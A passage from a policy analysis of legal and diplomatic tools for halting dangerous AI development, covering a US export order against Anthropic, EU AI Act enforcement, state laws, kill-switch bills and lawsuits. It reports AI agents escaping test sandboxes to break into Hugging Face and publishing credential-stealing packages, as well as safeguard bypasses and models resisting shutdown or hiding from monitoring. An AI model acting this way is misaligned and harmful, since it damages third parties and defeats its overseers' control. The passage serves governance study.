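| Access before release | Early access for officials to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with testing |
| Faster warnings | Prompt notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and a chance to test the new safeguards |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research |
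| A common standard | Work with officials and rival developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation |

Anthropic described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so not all of them resulted from the order. Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists only three, in more general terms: detecting and dealing with security risks, working with the government on standards for releases, and reporting malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms have still not been disclosed.

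Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass on how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone else could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have argued about the technique's score instead of whether the model was a weapon.

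The order got results quickly, but it gave Anthropic no dependable way to end the pressure by complying. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Even if Anthropic keeps its commitments, it can't control whether circumstances change, so q, the risk of punishment after complying, stays above zero in the decision rule. The letter also gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal if Lutnick changes his mind.

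Other developers may have learned more from the order than from the agreement that ended it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. He did not explain what kind of flaw would lead BIS to use them. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but called the episode an example of the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the same agency was allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China.

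### Is using a model an export?

The "is informed" letter to Anthropic was much broader than such letters normally are, because it covered a service and every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has regularly used these letters to stop chipmakers and equipment suppliers from selling to particular Chinese customers. Those letters concern a physical product, a known buyer and a country that the United States already restricts.

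BIS controls physical goods, software and "technology", which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use something. In an AI model, the clearest example is the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick went further by treating the model itself as controlled, without identifying what item the model was needed to develop, produce or use.

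Even if the model is controlled technology, the government must also show that using it amounts to receiving it. When a Fable 5 user in Toronto asks a question, Anthropic's computers receive it and send back an answer, but the model's weights stay where they are. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing also covered software. Its 2014 opinion, described in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, found that no export occurred as long as users did not download the program.

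The rules for foreign nationals inside the United States don't help the government much either. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, the version of a program that people can read. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology. By that standard, a Canadian programmer who uses Fable 5 in Boston has not received the model, just as someone who uses a search engine has not received its code.

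The government's best reply is that users can copy much of a model's ability without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained about DeepSeek, so it could hardly dismiss the danger. However, in a similar case, BIS does not treat giving object code, the version of a program that computers run, to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes a large, organised effort, which is a reason to restrict suspicious customers instead of every foreign user.

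Rozenshtein also considered the argument that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to develop software that export rules already cover, Anthropic would clearly have released that information. But this would justify controls only on such answers, which most users never ask for. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

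#### The military-intelligence rule

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a law that lets the Commerce Department place temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether he had held the consultations and given the public notice that this law requires before officials identify such a technology. Kessler later testified that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that "is informed" letters did not require such a review.

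The other ground was a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. It lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach those services. This was an odd basis for barring a Canadian programmer or a British bank. The government could argue that a spy might pose as a customer from any country, and a model that finds software flaws would clearly interest an intelligence service. But that argument could extend the rule to every country, and Mayer Brown called that use of the rule unprecedented.

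#### Published software and free speech

Export rules generally do not cover published software. Fable 5 was available to the public for three days before the order, which gave Anthropic a possible defence. But software normally counts as published only if people can get it and pass it on freely, and Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy.

The government faces a related difficulty in treating access to Fable 5 as an export. If giving someone access to a model releases its technology, Anthropic had already released Fable 5's technology to the public. Otherwise, people's use of the model involved no export for the government to control. This argument does not apply to Mythos 5, which was never public, and it would not protect Anthropic if it sent the weights abroad.

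The exception for published software reflects the constitutional right to free speech. In the 1990s the United States required licences to publish some encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel found that the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on his speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein wanted to publish code that other scientists could read and discuss. Few people can learn anything by reading model weights, so users who want to read a model's answers probably have the stronger free-speech claim.

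The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the smallest group it affected, foreign employees who work directly with Fable 5's weights. These employees probably receive controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all, but ordinary users almost certainly do not, at least under BIS's earlier explanation of the rules.

### The lawsuit and later legislation

Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion, sued on June 23. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion argued that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival in a business that depends on having the best models. It also claimed that the government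 had exceeded its powers under export law, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which the law on economic sanctions protects.

The court never ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Without a ruling, the government avoided a possible defeat and remained free to send another developer the same kind of letter.

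Congress has not settled the matter either. The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's powers to cloud services. It passed the House by 369 votes to 22 five months before the order, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it is still not law. The bill mainly concerns rented chips, and IAPS, a policy institute, criticises the Senate's version in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Even if the bill becomes law, the government would still have to establish that a particular model is a controlled item.

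Other proposals would give the government a direct power over models.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident outside structured testing | In a House committee since July |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department, with reviews by the National Security Agency | Before release, during a review of 30 to 60 days | In House committees |
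| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When a model poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people | Draft |

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would generally require a developer to carry out the reviewers' recommendations before releasing a model. The developer could still release it if the government missed its deadline. Under the bill, officials could have dealt with a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards before anyone depended on the model, if their tests had found it.

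Anthropic's draft comes closest to responding directly to the June order. It would bar any other federal agency from halting a model on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which summarises a Politico report. If Anthropic's account of the flaw is right, the Amazon demonstration would have fallen far short of the draft's threshold. Involving a judge would better protect developers against a mistaken or vindictive order. But officials might struggle to prove in time that a disaster was imminent, especially if the developer held most of the evidence.

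On October 16, China's government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft covers the weights and source code of products above certain performance thresholds. One category is models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Running such a model on computers abroad would count as an export, although open-source technology would be exempt. The draft excludes access through an API, which lets a customer's software use a hosted model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

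Under China's draft rules, a Chinese company could let a foreign customer use a controlled model running in Shanghai without an export licence, but it might need one to install the same model in Singapore. The American order of June treated both as exports. The Chinese approach is closer to the usual meaning of an export and gives developers published thresholds, but it does little to stop foreigners from misusing a hosted model. The draft was open for comment for a month. In the meantime, companies must register certain transfers of the listed technologies before making them, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

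### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

The Dutch government had run into similar problems when it tried to control a scientific finding. In early 2012 it told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send the revised manuscript on his airborne H5N1 experiments to the American journal *Science*. It relied on EU rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, which cover dangerous bird flu viruses and the knowledge needed to develop or produce them.

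Fouchier considered this censorship and at first said he would publish without permission. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, then applied for the licence under protest. The government granted it in late April, and *Science* published the paper, including its methods, in June.

Erasmus still wanted a court to decide whether it had needed the licence. The EU rules exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which means work done mainly to gain new knowledge and not directed primarily at a practical aim. Fouchier argued that his study was basic research and that its methods were already known. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government. It found that he had a practical aim, to learn how the virus could become airborne, and that he had combined known methods in a new way. It also held that courts should read the exemptions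 narrowly, because the rules were meant to prevent the spread of weapons.

The ruling worried other scientists because much of biology has some practical aim. The European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission that researchers might need permission to publish ordinary work on dangerous pathogens. The exemption for public information did little to help them, since a new finding is not public until someone publishes it.

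In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding who was right. The court held that Erasmus no longer had a legal interest in challenging the licence requirement because the government had granted the licence. By granting it, the government avoided a final judgment on the power it had asserted to block scientific papers. Bernstein's and Legion's cases also ended without a final ruling on the main question, after the government relaxed or withdrew its demand.

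The licence requirement also did little to contain the information. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published similar experiments in *Nature* in May 2012, a month before Fouchier's paper appeared. Kawaoka was subject to American export rules, which generally exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so a licence requirement in another country could not keep the general finding secret.

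The export licence requirement forced the Dutch government to decide whether publication was acceptable. That has some value when a paper contains instructions that nobody else has. But by the time officials considered the manuscript, Fouchier's group had already made the virus. Refusing the licence might have made the experiment harder for others to copy, but it could not have reduced the risk of an accident during the original work.

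### What the controls reach

Export law applies when something passes to a foreign country or a foreign person, but most of the dangerous work at a frontier AI developer can happen before that.

| Activity at an American developer | Does export law reach it? |
|---|---|
| Sending controlled model weights abroad | Yes |
| Letting foreign employees work with controlled weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
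| Letting foreigners use a hosted model | Disputed; Lutnick's order assumed that it does |
| Letting Americans use the same model at home | No |
| Publishing research findings | Generally not |
| Training or testing a new model at home with American staff | No |

The order left Anthropic free to train its next model during those 18 days. It also would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, because the models involved were being tested and the harm did not depend on giving a foreigner access to them. A company barred from serving foreign customers can still use its best model internally to help build the next one.

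The restriction on foreign employees is the only part that could slow research directly, since frontier developers recruit worldwide. Rozenshtein warned that it could exclude some of the people needed to fix the flaw, and that in the long run it would make it much harder for American companies to hire foreign talent. The restriction also applies regardless of how dangerous a person's work is, so a British safety researcher would lose access to the model while an American colleague could continue the riskiest experiments.

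Restricting a model to Americans also does not make it safe. The order would have allowed Anthropic to keep offering Fable 5 to Americans without fixing the flaw, which an American criminal could have exploited as easily as a foreign one. The order worked as an emergency stop only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that had checked every customer's nationality could have complied with the same order and kept the model running in the United States.

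Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and an American export licence requirement also has no practical effect on copies that people around the world have already downloaded. If other models can do the same thing, as Anthropic found with the exploit demonstration, restricting one of them gives defenders little extra time.

These limits matter less when a laboratory has a uniquely dangerous model and has not yet shared its weights. An export control could then prevent an irreversible transfer abroad. A government needs legal power over the research itself to stop the laboratory from training such a model.

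## Investigations, fines and orders to stop

A government with legal authority over a laboratory can demand its records, fine it or order it to stop. The European Union has gone furthest in giving itself these powers over AI developers. A few US states have passed laws, but proposals for stronger federal powers are still in Congress.

### The steps in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the law through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For models on the market before August 2025, they begin in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

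Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, have the heaviest duties. They must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. If the Commission suspects that a provider has neglected its duties, it can take these steps.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss a concern before making a formal request | Optional |
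| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It must state its purpose and legal basis |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
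| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to reply |

The law calls several of these steps "requests", but *Article 101* allows fines for developers that withhold documents, give misleading answers, refuse access to a model or fail to carry out a requested measure. The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

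A request for information under *Article 91* normally comes before an evaluation, but *Article 92* lets the AI Office skip this step if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the European Commission can demand, which may include source code, model weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. It can fine a developer that refuses, whereas METR and Apollo had to negotiate for their access inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

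*Article 93* of the Act also lets the Commission close a case if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers new safeguards during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make that promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its promise, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. That list is not exhaustive, but it is more specific than the open-ended terms on which Lutnick lifted Anthropic's export controls.

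If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. This power partly answers the objection that graduated pressure is too slow for irreversible dangers, although a developer could still train the model and use it internally.

In response to a draft of the procedure, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection for models under evaluation. The security concern is reasonable, because each additional person with access to a model's weights adds a way they could be stolen. The final rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols. They also give developers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, according to Digital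 Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. A developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The break-ins of summer 2026 were the Commission's first serious test. The Indian Express reported that on July 31, two days before the new powers began, an official said the Commission had heard from OpenAI and Anthropic and would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was then adding 38 people to monitor developers and that the Commission had launched a tool for whistleblowers.

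The Commission's first regulatory move under the Act was to request information from AI companies. By August 26 it had sent requests to more than 30 of them in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that the AI Office acted on the advice of its scientific panel, which includes Yoshua Bengio. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

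Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, said that developers' claims about a system's danger can also serve as marketing, according to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*. But she added that a company that really considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, but it could worsen relations with Washington, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

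The Commission has escalated gradually so far, and more than four months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Lutnick's export order against Anthropic, by contrast, took effect within hours and brought changes within 18 days. The Commission's approach gives companies a much better chance to learn what it wants and to defend themselves, but there is no evidence yet that the inquiry has made either company more careful. Both have slowed some of their work since July, though they presented those measures as their own decisions.

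### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act largely exempts research. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision that excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. A separate exemption covers models that exist solely for scientific research. The law's preamble, on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, says legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The European Commission's own guidance also says that research and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act.

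Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over the break-ins, since they happened during tests. A Commission official reads the exemption more narrowly, according to Punto Informatico. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but the Act applies if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

Where a developer never sells the model, the exemption's wording favours the lawyers, because it does not mention effects on the market. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the sandbox and reach the internet, so the exclusion does not seem to apply to them.

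The Commission has a stronger argument in OpenAI's case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the internal model. OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that if Sol brings the incident within the Act, OpenAI's report has to cover every model that played a significant part. Bloomberg's sources suggested another possibility, treating the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be easier to defend for a model that the developer went on to sell in the EU.

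The duty to report incidents also has a gap. The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that only steals data may not count. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, as does a voluntary code of practice that both companies have signed, but neither binds a court.

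OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages. Some of those packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. This would lower q, the risk of punishment after cooperating, in the decision rule. The protection should not excuse the failure that caused the incident if the developer leaves that failure uncorrected.

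The Commission should probably base its case on Sol and on the risk assessments for models sold in Europe. If it relies mainly on effects in the EU market and loses in court, other developers will know they can keep their riskiest models outside the Act by never releasing them.

### State laws in the United States

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI. Developers therefore mainly face state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI oversight, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). ARI counts three state laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but notes that such laws do not guarantee the frameworks are adequate.

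California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has a 72-hour reporting deadline and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

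SB 53 would probably not have required a report on a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count as critical incidents only if they cause death or injury. The other two categories are harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and LawAI notes that whether the main model in the break-in met that threshold cannot be determined from public data.

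California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition that would include loss of control. LawAI wants developers to report autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from their controls whether or not anyone is hurt, and the state to have power to investigate. Officials would learn much more about dangerous research with these changes, but SB 53 would still give them no power to stop it.

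### Proposals for emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create such a power at the federal level. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down.

The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident", in which a model resists a shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, escapes control, or unintentionally kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate. Developers could face penalties of $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

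The order would apply while the company appealed. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but if officials did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail automatically. The bill does not state how long an order can last or what a developer must do to have it lifted. Ted Lieu said in August that he wanted Congress to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but it was still in committee in late November.

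ARI's proposal would reach further into the research but make an order harder to maintain.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | ARI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What officials could stop | A model's operation and people's access to it | Development, internal use or release |
| When they could act | After a covered incident | When the activity risks causing severe harm or has already caused it |
| How long the order would last | No stated limit | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it |
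| Who would have to go to court | The developer, within 60 days | The government |
| What would happen if nobody decided | The developer's appeal to the department would fail | The order would lapse after a fixed period |

Suppose officials learned on a Monday morning that an unreleased model had repeatedly broken out of its sandbox. Under ARI's proposal, they could halt its training immediately but would have until Thursday morning to take their evidence to a judge. The halt would continue while the court considered the case on an expedited schedule. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would first have to establish that the escapes were not part of structured testing, and the bill does not expressly let them stop training.

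ARI's version suits uncertain dangers better because a mistaken order would end quickly. Its main weakness is that 72 hours is little time to gather substantial evidence about a model that only the developer understands. ARI would reduce this problem by having government examiners inspect every major developer from the start. Without such inspections, the short deadline might discourage officials from acting.

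### Security objections to shutdown systems

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip had a built-in way for the government to read encrypted messages, and researchers found a serious flaw in it in 1994. The article argues that a mandatory shutdown system would likewise give attackers a weakness to exploit. A malicious shutdown could do great damage as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents.

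The comparison overlooks that the Clipper Chip gave the government its own access, while under the Kill Switch Act officials would send an order and the developer would carry it out. A company that hosts its own model can already cut off every customer, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would also have the department consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving a service to a backup system or an older model. It should arguably also require tested backups, because a shutdown ordered in good faith could disrupt a power grid as badly as a malicious one.

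The article also warns that foreign governments will not want to run American AI agents that Washington can turn off. This objection is harder to answer. The June export order already showed foreign customers that they could lose access overnight, so rejecting the bill would not restore their confidence. A law with clear grounds and prompt court review might reassure them more than the current uncertainty, but some would still prefer a supplier outside the United States.

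The bill's exemption for "red-teaming or other structured testing" seems to cover the incidents that prompted the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so its supporters could argue that a model that has reached someone else's servers is no longer being red-teamed. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a developer would certainly rely on that phrase. Congress could fix this by stating that the exemption ends when a model leaves the test environment.

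### How much the penalties would hurt

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of one quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine on $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 12% |
| $20 million a day for 90 days | $1.8 billion | 11% |
| $2 million a day for 90 days | $180 million | 1% |
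| One violation of California's law | $1 million | 0.006% |

The EU's maximum fine would equal about 11 days of sales. California's would equal about eight minutes, so the publicity might hurt more than the fine. Some federal proposals are no tougher. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes one that would also set the penalty at $1 million per violation.

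The EU fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which matters because Anthropic is growing so fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A fine of 3% of a full year's revenue at that rate would be $168 million, or 1% of its revenue in the same quarter a year later. A decision in 2027 would use turnover for 2026, which is much higher but may fall short of $68 billion because the company was smaller in the spring.

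Suppose a developer expects a 50% chance of the $2.04 billion fine if it continues a risky project. The expected cost is $1.02 billion. If the new model raised the developer's annual revenue by 5%, it would bring in an extra $3.4 billion. Not all of that would be profit, because running a model is expensive, but the developer could still reasonably decide to risk the fine.

A daily penalty has a similar limit. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day. If an order affected a model that earned more than $20 million a day after costs, the company would make money by disobeying and paying the penalty. In practice it probably would not, because the government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a judge can lead to further penalties.

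Restricting sales would often cost a developer more than a fine. If the EU accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's revenue (an invented figure), withdrawing its models from the EU would cost the company $3.4 billion in sales each quarter. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market is therefore probably its strongest threat, at least against developers that sell widely in Europe.

### Constitutional limits on licensing research

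Any American law that required permission for AI research would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish between approving models and controlling research findings. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to develop a model but not its weights. Courts would probably accept a licensing system for models even if some protection applied, as long as the system had proper procedural safeguards.

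Secrecy rules for research would be much harder to defend. Stopping scientists from publishing is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and courts presume such bans unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A general fear that a training method might one day help someone build a dangerous AI would hardly be enough.

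Supporters of secrecy rules point to the Atomic Energy Act, under which the United States has restricted nuclear weapons information since 1946. The government used it in 1979 to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article, but another publication printed similar information, and the government then dropped the case. The law shows that Congress can restrict exceptionally dangerous research findings, but the case did not settle how far this power extends.

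A better reply is to license the hazardous activity and leave scientists free to discuss it. The United States already requires licences for nuclear reactors and controls who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. A similar licence for very large training runs, or for tests with safeguards switched off, should be more likely to survive a court challenge than a requirement to submit papers for approval. It would also apply before a laboratory has created the danger.

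In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing body must decide quickly, go to court itself and bear the burden of proof. ARI's 72-hour orders come close to that model. The Kill Switch Act leaves the developer to seek review, which would be a weakness if a court treated shutting down a model as a restriction on speech.

Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to grant these powers clearly, because courts doubt that agencies can find major new powers in old laws. That is another reason not to rely on export law to halt a model. Even with a new law, an agency may take years to make rules through the usual procedure, while the models change within months. Congress could shorten the delay by writing the emergency criteria into the law and leaving only technical details to the agency.

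### Lawsuits over dangerous development

Courts can also act without a new law. LawAI sees a plausible case for applying the federal computer-hacking statute to developers whose agents break into other companies' systems. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, and a company can say it never wanted its model to attack anyone. A New Jersey bill would avoid much of this problem by letting the state attorney general seek significant penalties from a developer whenever its AI system engages in criminal conduct. Both approaches apply only after harm has happened.

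On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

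Those laws let a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice, but the plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. An advocacy group can sometimes meet this condition by showing it spent money responding to the practice. California judges can also decline a case that would require them to do a regulator's job, which is a harder problem for plaintiffs. An order to halt frontier development would need a definition of the forbidden work, a way to check compliance and a condition for resuming. A judge may well prefer to leave those questions to lawmakers.

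Using the leaders' warnings as evidence could also discourage candour, because company lawyers will advise executives to say less about danger if their statements help opponents win in court. But the plaintiffs might obtain internal documents that show whether the companies' private assessments match their public statements, which would be useful even if the judge refused to stop the research.

Unlike a fine or an order against a single developer, the suit, if successful, would make all five companies stop at the same time, so none would fall behind the others by complying. But the resulting order would not bind their competitors in China.

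## Diplomacy when the laboratory is in another country

A foreign government usually cannot search a laboratory, question its staff or order it to stop. It has to persuade the laboratory's own government to act, and that government may be funding the research or may want the results for its economy or armed forces. The laboratory's government will restrain it only if it cares more about the foreign government's offers and threats than about the research. India kept its nuclear weapons programme because it valued the programme more than anything the United States offered.

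Diplomatic tools differ in how much they ask the home government to give up.

| Tool | What happens | What the home government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific contacts | Researchers warn colleagues abroad and try to agree on what is dangerous | Nothing |
| Private representations | Diplomats raise the problem out of public view | Little, since it can act without seeming to yield |
| Joint statements | Governments publicly endorse a principle | The freedom to ignore the principle without embarrassment |
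| Reciprocal limits | Each side restrains its own laboratories as long as the other does | The restrained research |
| Treaty | States accept binding limits, usually with inspections | The research and some secrecy |
| Coercion | Other states impose sanctions, sabotage the project or use force | Whatever those states can take away or destroy |

### Embryo editing in Russia

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world objected. Editing can cause unintended changes to DNA, which children born from edited embryos can pass on. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

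In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* that he was considering implanting edited embryos too, possibly before the end of the year. Rebrikov first planned to alter the same gene as He Jiankui, for women with HIV who did not respond to standard drugs. Rebrikov then turned to deaf couples who would otherwise pass on a mutation that causes deafness. Russia's rules on fertility treatment did not mention gene editing, so it was unclear whether he could go ahead.

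The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee after He Jiankui's announcement. In July 2019 its director-general accepted the committee's advice that regulators in all countries should not allow such work until they had properly considered its implications. That October, Russia's health ministry said it would be premature to permit clinical use of embryo editing, and referred to the WHO's position.

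Rebrikov had said he would not implant an edited embryo without permission, and he never received it. He continued to edit human eggs in the laboratory, but there is no public record of a pregnancy from the project.

The Russian regulator was therefore the immediate reason Rebrikov stopped. The WHO's statement probably helped, because it was addressed to regulators and gave the ministry a respectable reason to refuse. But Russian scientists had also criticised the plan, and the ministry might have refused on safety grounds alone. Rebrikov may also have had trouble finding patients. One deaf couple *Science* interviewed that October was undecided. Nobody can show that international pressure changed the outcome.

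The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The Russian government had no strategic interest in a handful of edited babies, and Rebrikov worked at state institutions that it could easily control. Frontier AI is much more valuable to the governments of the United States and China, and each government also fears what the other would do with a lead.

### American objections to European enforcement

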